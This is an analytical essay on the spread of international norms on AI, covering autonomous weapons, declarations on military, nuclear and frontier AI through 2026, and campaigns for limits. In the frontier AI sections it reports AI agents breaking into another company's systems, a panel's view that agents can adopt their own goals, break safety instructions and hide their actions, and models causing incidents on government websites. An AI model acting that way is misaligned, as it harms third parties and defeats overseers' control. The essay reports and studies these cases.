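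Air defence is their best evidence. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, because people react too slowly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust it. Bode and Tom Watts concluded in a 2021 study of air defence that operators often have too little time and information to do much more than approve the computer's recommendations.

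This practice has influenced official policy. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, a month after the campaign began. It exempted systems that defend bases and ships against sudden missile attacks from special review, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets. The experts' text of September 2026 includes limits on targets, area and time, and an off switch. Armies already run air defence in much the same way. As a result, weapons with very little human control set the standard for what is acceptable, although diplomats may have just thought these limits were sensible.

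More human control is not always safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them.

In Ukraine, the pressure for autonomy comes from jamming. Small attack drones need a radio link to their pilots, and both armies jam it. Engineers responded with software that lets a pilot choose a target and then follows it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In 2023 the makers of the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that it had attacked Russian forces on a small scale without a person approving the target.

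The experts' definition excludes weapons when a person decides on the specific target and the timing of the attack, so it seems to exclude a drone that only finishes an attack its pilot has begun. Bode and Huelss would expect diplomats to leave common practice alone like this. Another, simpler explanation is that without this exclusion, the definition would have covered ordinary guided missiles.

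The war in Ukraine supports their argument about who makes the decisions. Engineers and soldiers under great pressure have decided how much a pilot needs to do, with little involvement from diplomats. The war is weaker evidence that the resulting division of labour between pilot and software is a norm. A realist would say that a drone that depends on its pilot is useless once it loses its signal, and that an army fighting for survival will use whatever works. Both sides also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam and which keep the pilot in control to the end, so they want drones that hit their targets and don't value autonomy for its own sake. To show a norm, researchers would need to find officers who consider the software proper as well as necessary, or armies at peace that write the same division of labour into their manuals.

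### A majority without the leading powers

In life-cycle terms, the norm against autonomous weapons has emerged and begun to spread. The 42 countries that Brazil spoke for in 2025 equalled about a third of the CCW's membership, and their number grew by more than half in the following year. Although this looks like a tipping point, many governments would have declared their position around then anyway, because the experts' mandate was due to run out in 2026 and campaigners were collecting supporters for that date. Governments that say they are ready to negotiate have also not yet accepted any limit on their own forces.

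None of the states that matter most voted for the 2026 resolution. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed it, and China abstained. Realists would expect this of countries that are developing the weapons, but they would have more trouble explaining why France, Germany and Italy, which have large arms industries, still called for negotiations. Perhaps these governments hoped to write a treaty that exempted their own weapons, or expected Russia to block any treaty and thought they could support negotiations without giving anything up.

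Løvold thinks that states which want a treaty must now negotiate it elsewhere, as Canada did for landmines. If Petrova is right that great-power opposition encourages smaller states to lead, the candidates include the seven that wanted a protocol within a year. Like the landmine ban, such a treaty would do some good even without the great powers. But the states that joined might have to fight enemies with faster weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, which would be bound by a protocol while China, Russia and North Korea stayed outside it. The states that recently left the landmine treaty because of Russia would presumably share this concern.

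Armies' use of some autonomous weapons does not rule out a ban, since landmines were in arsenals all over the world when the treaty banning them was signed in 1997. But soldiers had begun to doubt the value of mines. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, publicly supported a ban. The war in Ukraine, by contrast, is giving commanders reasons to want more autonomy in their drones.

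## The diplomatic record: how far AI norms have spread among states

Besides holding talks on autonomous weapons, governments have signed declarations on AI ethics, military AI in general, who may launch nuclear weapons, and keeping the most capable models under human control. These norms are at different stages of the life cycle, so it makes little sense to ask how far they have spread as a whole. The most widely supported norm also requires the least of states.

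The stages in this table are judgements. Each count has a date because governments keep joining.

| Norm | Widest support | Important states missing | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ethical principles | 193 UNESCO members, November 2021 | None of the main AI powers, counting OECD and G20 texts | Mostly none, except where laws followed | Cascade |
| Responsible military use | About 60 states in September 2024, but 35 in February 2026 | Russia throughout, China since 2024, the United States in 2026 | None | Emergence, stalled near the tipping point |
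| Human control over nuclear launch | Four of the nine nuclear powers, November 2024 | Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | None | Emergence |
| Human control over frontier AI | 20 states, 21 September 2026 | The United States and China | Little outside the EU | Emergence |

### General principles

In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and six other governments agreed that AI should be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a longer recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The United States was outside UNESCO at the time, but in March 2024 it sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

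Finnemore and Sikkink put a norm's tipping point at about a third of states, and this norm passed it years ago. But most of the principles are so general that a government could adopt them without changing anything. One of the few specific clauses in the UNESCO text rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China accepted that text and still uses AI to watch its population on a huge scale. Conduct has changed most clearly where a binding law followed the principles, as in the European Union, whose AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025.

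Recent summits added more signatures of the same kind. Fifty-eight countries, not including the United States, signed the Paris statement on the day it was issued in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), and later lists were slightly longer. A year later in New Delhi, the United States did sign a statement in favour of trustworthy AI. That same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected any global governance of AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026). The American government evidently did not think the statement committed it to much.

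### Military use

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that policymakers discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons until 2023. In February of that year the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where about 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action". The United States also launched a declaration on responsible military use, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a more detailed text, but China did not.

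The third summit, planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 governments that attended, 35 signed the final text, but the United States and China did not.

Just under a third of the world's governments signed up to this norm in Seoul, but the number of signatories fell by more than two fifths at the next summit. No state that signed in Seoul has formally withdrawn, so those figures overstate the decline. Many more states will support the idea when they only have to vote for it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against.

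There is some evidence of changed conduct, but the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and NATO did so in 2021, before any of these summits. The declarations therefore can't have caused Western military policy, though they may have spread it to other countries.

### Nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations* counts this as one of the few existing red lines on AI.

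The Lima agreement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that wrongly reported an incoming attack could still lead a president to launch.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so support from a third of all governments is the wrong measure here. The four that have made pledges on AI own about half of the world's warheads, and Russia owns most of the rest. There is no treaty, but WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, urged UN members in September 2025 to sign a binding agreement. Late that year the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with about 115 votes in favour. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. Their votes do not necessarily mean that they want AI to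 launch missiles, since nuclear powers usually oppose texts that other countries write about their arsenals.

Self-interest explains the pledges well. Most leaders would want to keep the power to start a war, so they give up nothing by refusing to hand it to a computer. The norm would matter more to a government that feared an attack might kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s and built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Duty officers in a bunker apparently still had to take the last step. Outsiders cannot inspect how any country's system works today, so they cannot tell whether the pledges have changed it.

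### Frontier AI before September 2026

At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed, but neither promised to test a model or to stop building one. Six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. Most have done so, in documents they wrote themselves and can revise.

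The EU's AI Act is the main internationally binding law on frontier AI. Since August 2025, it has required companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of development. In response, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). His comparison frames AI as belonging to a class of goods that states already consider themselves responsible for.

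Støre recruited other leaders by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney was also discussing AI rules with President Macron around that time and has proposed an international body for "technology stability".

### The General Assembly week

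On Monday 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review their findings.

Researchers had long argued that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the graver one is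 that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable agents.

The same day Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and make three requests, as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out:

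- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to the expertise they need.
- UN members should "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds of capability.

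In this list, the leaders ask much more of companies than of themselves. They want testing to be mandatory but do not promise to pass a law requiring it. They do not mention superintelligence or ask anyone to slow down.

In his 2026 farewell address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). He also proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Guterres had been warning the General Assembly about AI since 2017 (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*), but in 2026 he could point to a recent incident.

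President Trump, speaking on the same day, rejected a "globalist scheme" and, Global Times reports, said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He also promised to be very careful and boasted of a large lead over China. So Trump accepted, at least in words, that the technology needs watching, but objected to anyone outside the United States doing it. Støre complained in an interview that he heard Trump say that only beating China mattered.

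The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for the kind of cooperation that Trump had refused. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) focuses on this contrast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common system for reporting them. Clément Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, agreed about reporting but warned against science-fiction imagery. According to Xinhua, he was more worried about powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries.

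Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would slow down if they saw a threat. Both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for pacing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases did not break that promise, but they show how little it requires while the companies themselves decide what counts as a threat.

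*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports what governments said about AI at a UN Security Council meeting. France, which held the Council's presidency and had called the meeting, wanted AI development to keep pace with people's ability to understand and control it, under rules agreed at the UN. Britain asked for safety and transparency from companies. China called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide for itself how.

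None of these governments argued that it was acceptable to build AI that people cannot control. They disagreed about who should prevent this and whether preventing it might mean slowing down. The principle of human control is therefore much less contested than an international body to enforce it. The United States and Russia, the two governments most opposed to such a body, both have a veto in the Council, so a binding resolution had no chance.

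### Twenty states out of 193

Sources differ on how many countries signed the Call. On 21 September the Finnish president's office announced 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The numbers differ because the list has two names from Finland and one from the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries and the Commission, and on 24 September Aguirre gave 22 countries. More governments may have joined, since the Call remained open. The higher figures may also count people as countries, since the original list has 22 names, or 21 without the Commission's president.

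Finnemore and Sikkink's usual minimum for a tipping point is a third of states, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members. The Call opened with 20, just over 10 percent and 44 short of that minimum. Counting every EU member because the Commission's president signed would add 19 states and bring the total to only 39, and she cannot sign for France, which had not joined.

The first twenty signatories were not all rich or Western. Eleven were European, but the group also included Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. It included no Latin American countries.

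Which states have not signed matters more than how many have. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the governments that had not signed. The United States and China are both critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, because their companies build nearly all frontier models. If the other 191 states joined without them, those companies could carry on as before. If only the United States and China signed, the total would be 2 of 193 states, far below any tipping point, but the norm would cover most of the work it is meant to control.

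The twenty signatories have some leverage, though they did not threaten to use it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and its most important optics come from Germany. European governments can also close their markets to unsafe models, one of the measures that Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, demanded that week.

BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails. At the Security Council, China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says it does not oppose UN oversight. Yet China did not sign a text that recommends exploring such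 oversight. It may have disliked a text that others had written, or preferred a forum where it has more allies. China can also support UN oversight without having to submit to it while the United States blocks it, so its statements are weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its laboratories.

American opposition may have helped the Call by leaving the lead to smaller states, as Petrova argues it did for the landmine ban. Støre described himself and his allies as leaders who step forward and take responsibility when others will not. The states' interests offer another explanation, since countries without frontier AI companies share the danger but get less of the profit. That does not explain very well why Norway acted before dozens of other countries in the same position.

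### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

Seven weeks after the Call, nine states and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that they promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The signatories begin the declaration with the benefits of AI. They reaffirm their interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" and call it an unprecedented driver of progress (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

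Nine states make up less than 5 percent of the UN's membership and less than half the number that had signed the Call. Canada and Finland signed both texts, so the two documents together cover at most 27 states, counting only the Call's launch signatories.

The totals are also not directly comparable. In September the leaders mainly said what others should do, while in Paris the signatories, who included companies that build the models, made promises of their own. The norm life cycle was designed for states, which decide whether to send armies and grant the vote. Private companies do most of the work on frontier AI, so a norm could in principle take hold among them while their governments refuse to endorse it. But a company can drop a voluntary promise as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, and no government is accountable for it.

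A few governments have begun to act. Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI, including its security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20. These steps suggest that the issue has outlasted the news about Hugging Face, but none of them yet limits what anyone may build.

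### Are there too many declarations?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks that a growing number of declarations can weaken a norm. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), he and Josh Cowls compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that they largely came down to five. They argued that having many texts creates redundancy where they overlap and confusion where they differ and, worse, lets organizations shop for the principles they like best.

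States seem to endorse AI norms selectively. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but signed the one in New Delhi a year later. China endorsed the text on military AI in The Hague but not the more detailed one in Seoul. Each government can point to a document it has signed and call itself responsible, which makes it harder for others to shame it.

Defenders of non-binding commitments usually point out that some have preceded law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not legally binding, but its contents became two treaties that came into force in 1976. The EU based the definition of AI in its AI Act on the OECD's. Like the stories of technological restraint, these examples may be unrepresentative, because people remember the declarations that became law and forget the rest. The General Assembly's declaration on human cloning, for example, is still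 non-binding after more than twenty years.

Floridi's objection seems strongest against the general principles, where each new text adds little to the last. It is weaker against the texts on frontier AI, which have become more specific. Bletchley produced a warning, the Call then covered testing, incident reports and a possible institution, and some of the companies later made promises in Paris. As a result, fewer governments sign these texts.

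Nuclear safety shows how suddenly a voluntary text can become law. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that might spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union did not promptly tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. That September, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification. They needed the disaster to prompt them, but they could act within five months partly because the guidelines gave them a starting point. Incident reporting is also the measure common to the Call, the Paris Declaration and the briefings of all four speakers at the Security Council, so it is probably the part of the frontier AI norm closest to becoming a treaty.

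## Campaign studies: who promotes limits on advanced AI and who resists

People outside government had been asking for limits on advanced AI for three and a half years before Norway and Finland launched their Call in September 2026. Scientists and campaign groups began with open letters, and frontier AI companies later made similar appeals. Campaign researchers try to determine which appeals changed what governments did. The table lists the main appeals.

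| Date | Who spoke | What they asked for | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI scientists and technology executives | A six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | AI scientists and heads of AI companies | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| September 2025 | Over 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates | International red lines by the end of 2026 | UN General Assembly week |
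| October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, clergy and celebrities | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute |
| July 2026 | Over 1,300 employees of AI companies | American help in building the means to slow AI down | Open letter |
| September 2026 | Over 70 British lawmakers | A national ban on superintelligence and an international agreement | ControlAI |
| September 2026 | Heads of the leading AI companies | A slower pace | Essay and social media |
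| November 2026 | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI | New laws and shared limits | Their own websites |

### How to tell whether a campaign worked

The British lawmakers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they asked him to support a bill against superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government rejected the bill. But eleven days later, Burnham was planning to use the presidency to broker a global deal on AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

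This looks like a partial success, but the timing is weak evidence that the lawmakers influenced Burnham, who might have announced the same plan if they had never written. During those eleven days, the heads of the biggest AI companies called for a slower pace, and Norway and Finland launched their Call. British governments had also wanted to lead on AI diplomacy since the Bletchley summit.

Evidence that campaigners influenced a government is stronger when officials say who persuaded them, or when the government repeats an unusual phrase that campaigners used first. Even then, politicians may be quoting respected people to justify decisions they had already made.

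### The letters of 2023

No leading company paused after the letter of March 2023, although more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. But twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded in April, writing that they shared some of the letter's concerns and asking for a world summit on AI.

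The May statement was a single sentence that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any particular action, which probably helped persuade the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech in September. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October in the speech announcing the AI Safety Institute.

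The statement reached both leaders, but its effect on policy is less certain. Britain had already promised £100 million for the institute's forerunner in April, five weeks before the statement appeared. The governments at Bletchley later warned of catastrophic harm but did not use the word "extinction".

The institute later influenced policy. On 30 November 2026 Burnham urged other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). The institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the 2023 letters helped to create the institute, part of their effect came three years later, and a researcher who looked only at the months after the letters would miss it.

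### Red lines, superintelligence and lawmakers

The organizers of the red lines appeal gave examples of what to prohibit, such as AI that copies itself without permission, but left governments to choose the lines. They set the end of 2026 as the deadline for an agreement. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached one.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a month later, demanded a ban and drew an unusually broad group of signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, although they had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

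Campaigners broadened the coalition further in 2026. American unions, Christian groups, a conservative family-policy institute and the Progressive Democrats of America endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping people in charge of AI. By September, millions of people had backed a demand for human control, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). This breadth makes it harder to dismiss the cause as partisan, but the supporters may agree on little beyond the general call for human control.

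ControlAI lobbies legislators directly. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. The British total is less than a tenth of the combined membership of the two Houses of Parliament, though it includes a former minister for AI.

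ControlAI attributes this support partly to the thousands of messages that citizens sent. That is plausible, but campaign groups have a reason to claim success, and the lawmakers who accept a briefing may already have been worried. The group could test its influence by inviting lawmakers in a random order and checking whether those it had already invited were more likely to sign than those it had not yet invited.

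### The insiders speak, July to November 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not yet call for a slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026). By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist.

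In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed evaluators inside the companies, a pace set jointly by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace.

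The spread of the word "pacing" is easy to trace. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, saying the world might one day need "to pace the rate of AI advancement" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei's title echoed the letter's, and later in September the UN Secretary-General called for "responsible pacing". The term is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely, but this shows only that the language spread.

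Coxon's resignation may have had more effect on governments. Støre said that a warning from an Anthropic researcher, almost certainly Coxon, prompted him to recruit other leaders for the Call.

The company leaders returned to the subject on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes new laws, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports their warning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Such limits go further than asking companies to test their models, because passing a test would not be enough.

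### Why people listen to them

Scientists have authority because they understand the technology, and Hinton and Bengio have more because they are warning about their own life's work. But other leading scientists disagree with them, so a politician can usually find an expert to support either side.

Campaign groups get most of their authority from the people who sign their letters. Their advantage is that they keep briefing legislators after news coverage fades, as ControlAI did for almost two years before the letter to Burnham.

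Religious leaders can say that something is wrong regardless of how likely it is to cause harm, and they have no AI products to sell. The Vatican promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Pakpahan and Ermansyah apply the norm life cycle to the Call in *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics*. They find that companies, international organisations and civil society played critical roles, but that important actors still resist its principles and poorer countries often lack the means to apply them.

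Pope Leo XIV went further in May 2026, when he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, as Newsweek reported in November. In October he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles were already known and needed institutions to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News. An encyclical can reach parishes in countries where no AI campaign group has an office. There is no clear case yet of a government changing its AI policy because of it.

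Unlike these people, mid-sized states such as Norway and Finland can invite other governments to negotiate, and they have little commercial stake in frontier AI. Britain's position is more awkward, because it offers itself as a neutral mediator while hosting the headquarters of Google DeepMind.

### Companies that warn about what they build

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules for the industry's benefit. He argues that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If, for example, audits and evaluators cost 20 million dollars a year, a company with sales of 20 billion dollars would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, but most start-ups would go bankrupt.

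The objection depends on which companies the law would cover. Amodei wants rules for frontier AI, which very few start-ups build. Sacks is more worried about rules for the many small custom models that businesses use, and a law that covered them would fit his description much better. But safety advocates have their own reasons to include some small models, since people can download them and remove the safeguards.

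Critics on the left share the suspicion but draw a different conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design that regulation.

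Self-interest explains some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Export controls on chips hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and his proposed crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's) would too. But he also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That would delay whichever company was ahead and give its rivals time to catch up.

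Anthropic had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, but in October it damaged its own case with a draft bill that would have done so. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company later retreated from parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless strict federal rules replace them.

Insiders' first defence is that they know things nobody else does. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, which outsiders could not have discovered. But insiders also choose when to share what they know. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused incidents on government websites. The company told officials on 8 October, and one of them complained that it had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic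 says it briefed them once its reviews were complete. Whether or not the delay was justified, the episode is a good reason to have the independent evaluators that Amodei himself recommends.

Their other defence is that they make sacrifices. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. It also refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at competing companies then urged their own employers to resist the same pressure. These sacrifices are real, but the AI companies are still building more capable models, whereas the biologists who warned about mirror life stopped trying to create it.

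Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In the meantime, he hopes to start a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This resembles a norm cascade, except that the companies are competing for staff rather than seeking esteem. The evidence is mainly his own account.

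An interest-based explanation accounts for most of this behaviour. Each company may want everyone to slow down but fear doing so alone, so it asks the government to bind them all. If a company held back for a long time while its competitors did not, that would be evidence of a norm, but six weeks is too short to tell.

The warnings could still work even if the people giving them had bad motives. The chemical companies' scare stories were self-interested too, and they helped bring about the ban on gas.

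### The opponents

President Trump blames "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger of AI. David Sacks, who thinks safety is the developers' job, said "this is becoming a panic" in a CBS News interview (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also argues that companies that want to slow down can do so without permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

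He is right that nothing prevents a company from slowing down alone, and it is fair to ask why the companies have done so little of it. But a company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a demand that they stop asking for an exemption "so you can form a cartel". A law would solve both problems, but Sacks opposes the one Amodei has proposed.

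Inside knowledge gets AI companies a hearing, but it does not make politicians trust them, and many politicians object to the executives who warn about AI. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers of both parties told Curi that executives promise prosperity and predict doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody should trust billionaires to keep people safe. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside his own company.

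The White House has also given the companies a voluntary alternative to legislation. On 29 September six of them signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei counts the accord as progress because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the accord spreads a practice Amodei wanted and also gives Congress a reason to wait.

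Some investors make a moral argument for speed. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and compared this to murder. If people accepted this argument, delay would become shameful, so he is promoting his own norm as well as resisting someone else's. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than 100 million dollars to oppose strict state AI laws and the candidates who support them. Greg Brockman, another early backer of the group, co-wrote OpenAI's appeal for limits fifteen months later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

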